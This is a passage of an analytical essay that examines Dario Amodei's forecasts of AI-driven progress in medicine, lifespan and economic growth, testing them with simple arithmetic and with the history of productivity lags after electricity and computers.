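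| Forecast | Slowest step | Delay or ceiling? | Possible in ten years without faster institutions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious disease | Reaching people who are poor, remote or unwilling | Mostly a ceiling | For many diseases in rich countries, but not worldwide |
| A fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths and new cases | Treating nearly every patient, and following healthy people for years to test prevention | Both | Much better treatments, yes; a 95% fall, very unlikely |
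| A human lifespan of 150 years | Waiting for people to grow old | Delay | Perhaps the discovery, but not the proof |
| Growth of 20% a year in poor countries | Building power plants, roads and factories, and reforming governments | Ceiling | No |

Amodei accepted that poverty limits the worldwide eradication of infectious diseases, and he thought germs that keep evolving resistance in hospitals might survive. Altering mosquitoes so they cannot carry a disease would avoid much of that limit, because a few releases replace millions of separate treatments. But a government must permit each release, so a few officials could also block the whole project.

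The cancer forecast goes further than the trend that he cites for it. He noted that death rates have fallen about 2 percent a year for decades, and concluded that people were on course to eliminate most cancer this century. After 100 years at that rate, the share of today's death rate that remains would be

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

which is a fall of 87 percent. A 95 percent fall would take nearly 150 years at the same rate. To achieve it in ten, death rates would have to fall about 26 percent every year.

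Good drugs alone could not achieve this, because the fall in deaths is roughly

share of patients treated × share of treated patients cured.

Even a perfect cure would have to reach 95 percent of patients, and the hepatitis C cures have fallen far short of that. Cancer patients are more likely to seek treatment than people with a hidden infection, so a cure for cancer would probably spread further. But no health system reaches 95 percent of patients with an expensive treatment soon after its approval.

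Growth of 20 percent a year runs into a limit on investment. Suppose a country needs $2.50 of buildings, roads and equipment for each dollar of yearly output, and 5 percent of them wear out each year. To keep that ratio as it grows, it must invest

(growth rate + 5%) × 2.5

of its output. At 10 percent growth this is 37.5 percent, close to what the fastest-growing East Asian economies invested at their peaks. At 20 percent growth it is 62.5 percent. A country with an average income of $2,000 could not live on the rest, so it would need huge sums from abroad, or AI would have to make its capital far more productive. Amodei's "dream scenario" would also multiply a country's output sixfold in ten years, and nobody could describe that country as looking the same from the outside.

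### Why a doubled lifespan is the hardest to confirm

Amodei argued that a lifespan of 150 years would continue a trend, because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century. But much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood. If a third of the children in a country die at age one and everybody else dies at 60, life expectancy is about 40. Saving all the children raises it to 60, although still nobody lives past 60. Amodei acknowledged that doctors would have to slow ageing itself this time, but thought that the trend was still informative. It seems a weak guide to how far ageing can be slowed. He also cited drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, which is more relevant but far short of doubling.

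Even if researchers found the right drug, a ten-year trial could not show that it worked. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If that risk starts at 1 in 1,600 a year at age 30, half of all people die by about 83. If a drug taken from age 30 slowed ageing so that the risk doubled only every 16 years, half of the people who took it would live to about 120.

In a ten-year trial of this drug in 30-year-olds, about 8 per 1,000 people taking it would die, compared with 10 per 1,000 in the placebo group. Researchers would need more than 30,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even then, they could not distinguish this drug from one that cut the risk of death by about a fifth at every age, which would give nearly the same result but add only about three years to life.

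Older volunteers die sooner, so a trial could finish faster with them. But a trial in 80-year-olds would measure the effect of starting the drug at 80, which may be much smaller than the effect of taking it over a lifetime.

For this reason Amodei thought the most important need might be a reliable sign of ageing that a doctor could measure in a blood sample or scan. It would have to be one that a drug cannot improve without also slowing ageing. Researchers would then have to show that people whose measurements improve live longer, which takes many decades for a lifespan of 150.

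### If institutions did move fast enough

A writer who grants that institutions must speed up faces a different objection, that a society whose hospitals, regulators and governments could deliver all of this within a decade would hardly look like today's. The successes Amodei forecasts would also change society. Suppose an American works from 22 to 67 and dies at 80, after 45 years of work and 13 of retirement. If she lived to 150 and still retired at 67, she would have 83 years of retirement. To keep the original ratio of work to retirement, she would have to work until about 121. Amodei expected longer lives to rescue Social Security by improving the ratio of workers to retired people, but this would happen only if Congress raised the retirement age by decades and people accepted it.

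Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, thinks visible disruption would come before the fast science. Its *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites Amodei's essay as an example of the view it rejects. Epoch AI lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judges that only six, including one of the five most important, can be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others include preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI system that could do the whole job would need such a range of abilities that companies could already have used it, or its predecessors, to replace many other workers.

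AI companies could also earn more by automating ordinary work than by automating research. Epoch AI estimates that research and development accounts for only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9 percent annual growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and that Americans spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. It expects several waves of job losses to transform public opinion about AI before any explosion of medical progress begins.

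Mathematics has provided a counterexample since Epoch AI published this argument. In October 2026, OpenAI's model produced hundreds of results while AI still had no clear effect on national productivity. But mathematics is almost entirely abstract reasoning, so the example is weak evidence about medicine. Epoch AI's order of events also depends on firms adopting AI quickly once it can do the work. If they take decades, as firms did with computers, AI could transform a few laboratories while most offices stay much as they are.

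This last possibility is the best defence of a familiar-looking future, but it requires AI to spread quickly through laboratories, drug regulators and hospitals, and slowly through nearly everything else. Laboratories might adopt AI quickly, since researchers choose many of their own tools. Fast adoption in hospitals is harder to believe, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The unevenness also could not last if treatments worked as well as Amodei hopes, because longer lives would force changes in pensions, careers and inheritance.

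A society might feel very different to the people in it even if its streets looked familiar. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, accepted most of Amodei's hopeful predictions for the sake of argument, but raised the concern that people who depend on artificial geniuses for progress would become "passive spectators" of their own history. Altman's and Amodei's familiar scenes leave this change out, because people could still do things like swim in a lake after becoming spectators.

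### How much can history prove?

The premise that institutions change slowly relies heavily on the history of electricity and computers. Steam, electric power and computers took about 80, 40 and 24 years to affect national productivity, but three cases can support almost any forecast. Each lag was on average about 45 percent shorter than the one before, which would make the next one 13 years. On that trend, AI should have raised productivity growth by 2025 if we count from AlexNet in 2012, or should do so in 2035 if we count from ChatGPT. If AI takes as long as computers did, the dates are 2036 and 2046. This range covers most of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics, so the historical lags can't settle it.

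Economists also disagree about what caused the lags. David thought that mismeasurement, exaggerated expectations and slow reorganisation each explained part of the computer paradox. To the extent that statisticians missed real gains, people benefited from computers before the figures showed it, and the lag is weaker evidence that institutions change slowly. David also noted that rapid innovation with slow growth in total factor productivity was normal in the United States from the 1830s to the 1880s, when most of the growth in output per hour came from investment in more machinery. The pattern that surprised Solow in 1987 may therefore be common, and it need not mean that a productivity surge will follow.

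People who knew this history in the 1990s drew opposite conclusions from it. In July 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that computers and telecommunications were part of a change that comes perhaps once in a century. American output per hour had grown only 0.83 percent a year since 1988. The economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt answered in 1997 that the country might face a long transition in which the problems would change but never go away. David, who recounts the exchange, took a position between them. Productivity growth had already begun to speed up and stayed high until 2004, so Greenspan was closer to the truth about those years, but the slowdown after that fits Blinder and Quandt's view better.

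The historical lags also fit Amodei's main forecasts poorly, because they run until a technology raises the productivity of an entire economy, while his forecasts concern health. The Salk vaccine nearly ended polio in the United States within ten years without any measurable surge in national productivity. The history of drugs and vaccines is a better guide for medicine than the history of factories, and it includes both quick successes and very slow ones.

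David nevertheless drew one lesson from the early days of electricity that applies to forecasts of every kind. He borrowed the name for the age-related loss of close-up vision, presbyopia, to describe enthusiasts as having "technological presbyopia" when they see a technology's distant future clearly but have a blurred view of the obstacles just ahead. His example was electrical engineers in the early twentieth century, who correctly foresaw how electric motors would transform factories but underestimated how long the change would take.

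Amodei is only partly an example, because he lists the obstacles at length, but he underestimates them. He allowed one year for a very effective drug, so three tries would take three years and leave most of a decade for delivery. The lung drug rentosertib will need 10 or 11 years for one try, even if all goes well. It is not the spectacularly effective kind of drug he had in mind, but that difference doesn't explain the whole gap.

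A distant forecast can be right even when David's diagnosis applies, as the electrical engineers' forecast was. He also described the opposite error, in which observers disappointed by slow progress dismiss the technology altogether. And he warned that success is never guaranteed, because a society can spend years exploring uses for a technology that turn out to be dead ends. An enthusiast can always answer disappointment by asking for more time, so "technological presbyopia" is a good reason to check near-term estimates but doesn't prove that a long-term forecast will come true.

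### The same pairing as a warning

A writer can depict fast technology and slow institutions without inconsistency when the depiction is a warning. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it was unclear whether its social and political systems were mature enough to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse raised the same worry by imagining leaders facing the Cuban Missile Crisis in 31 hours. In both cases the danger comes from the mismatch in speed, and neither warning requires slow institutions to deliver anything on time.

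Slow institutions also delay helpful uses of AI more than harmful ones. Arena Magazine pointed out that people who obey the law would have to wait for regulators before benefiting from AI, while criminals would ignore the rules. A hospital can't give patients a new drug until a regulator approves it, but a hacker doesn't need approval. Slower institutions therefore make the hopeful forecast less likely and the warning more serious.

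Amodei holds both views, and they are compatible, because a government could be good at approving vaccines and bad at restraining a dangerous technology. But if he doubts that governments are mature enough to control AI, he has less reason to expect them to reform drug trials and transform poor economies in the same few years.
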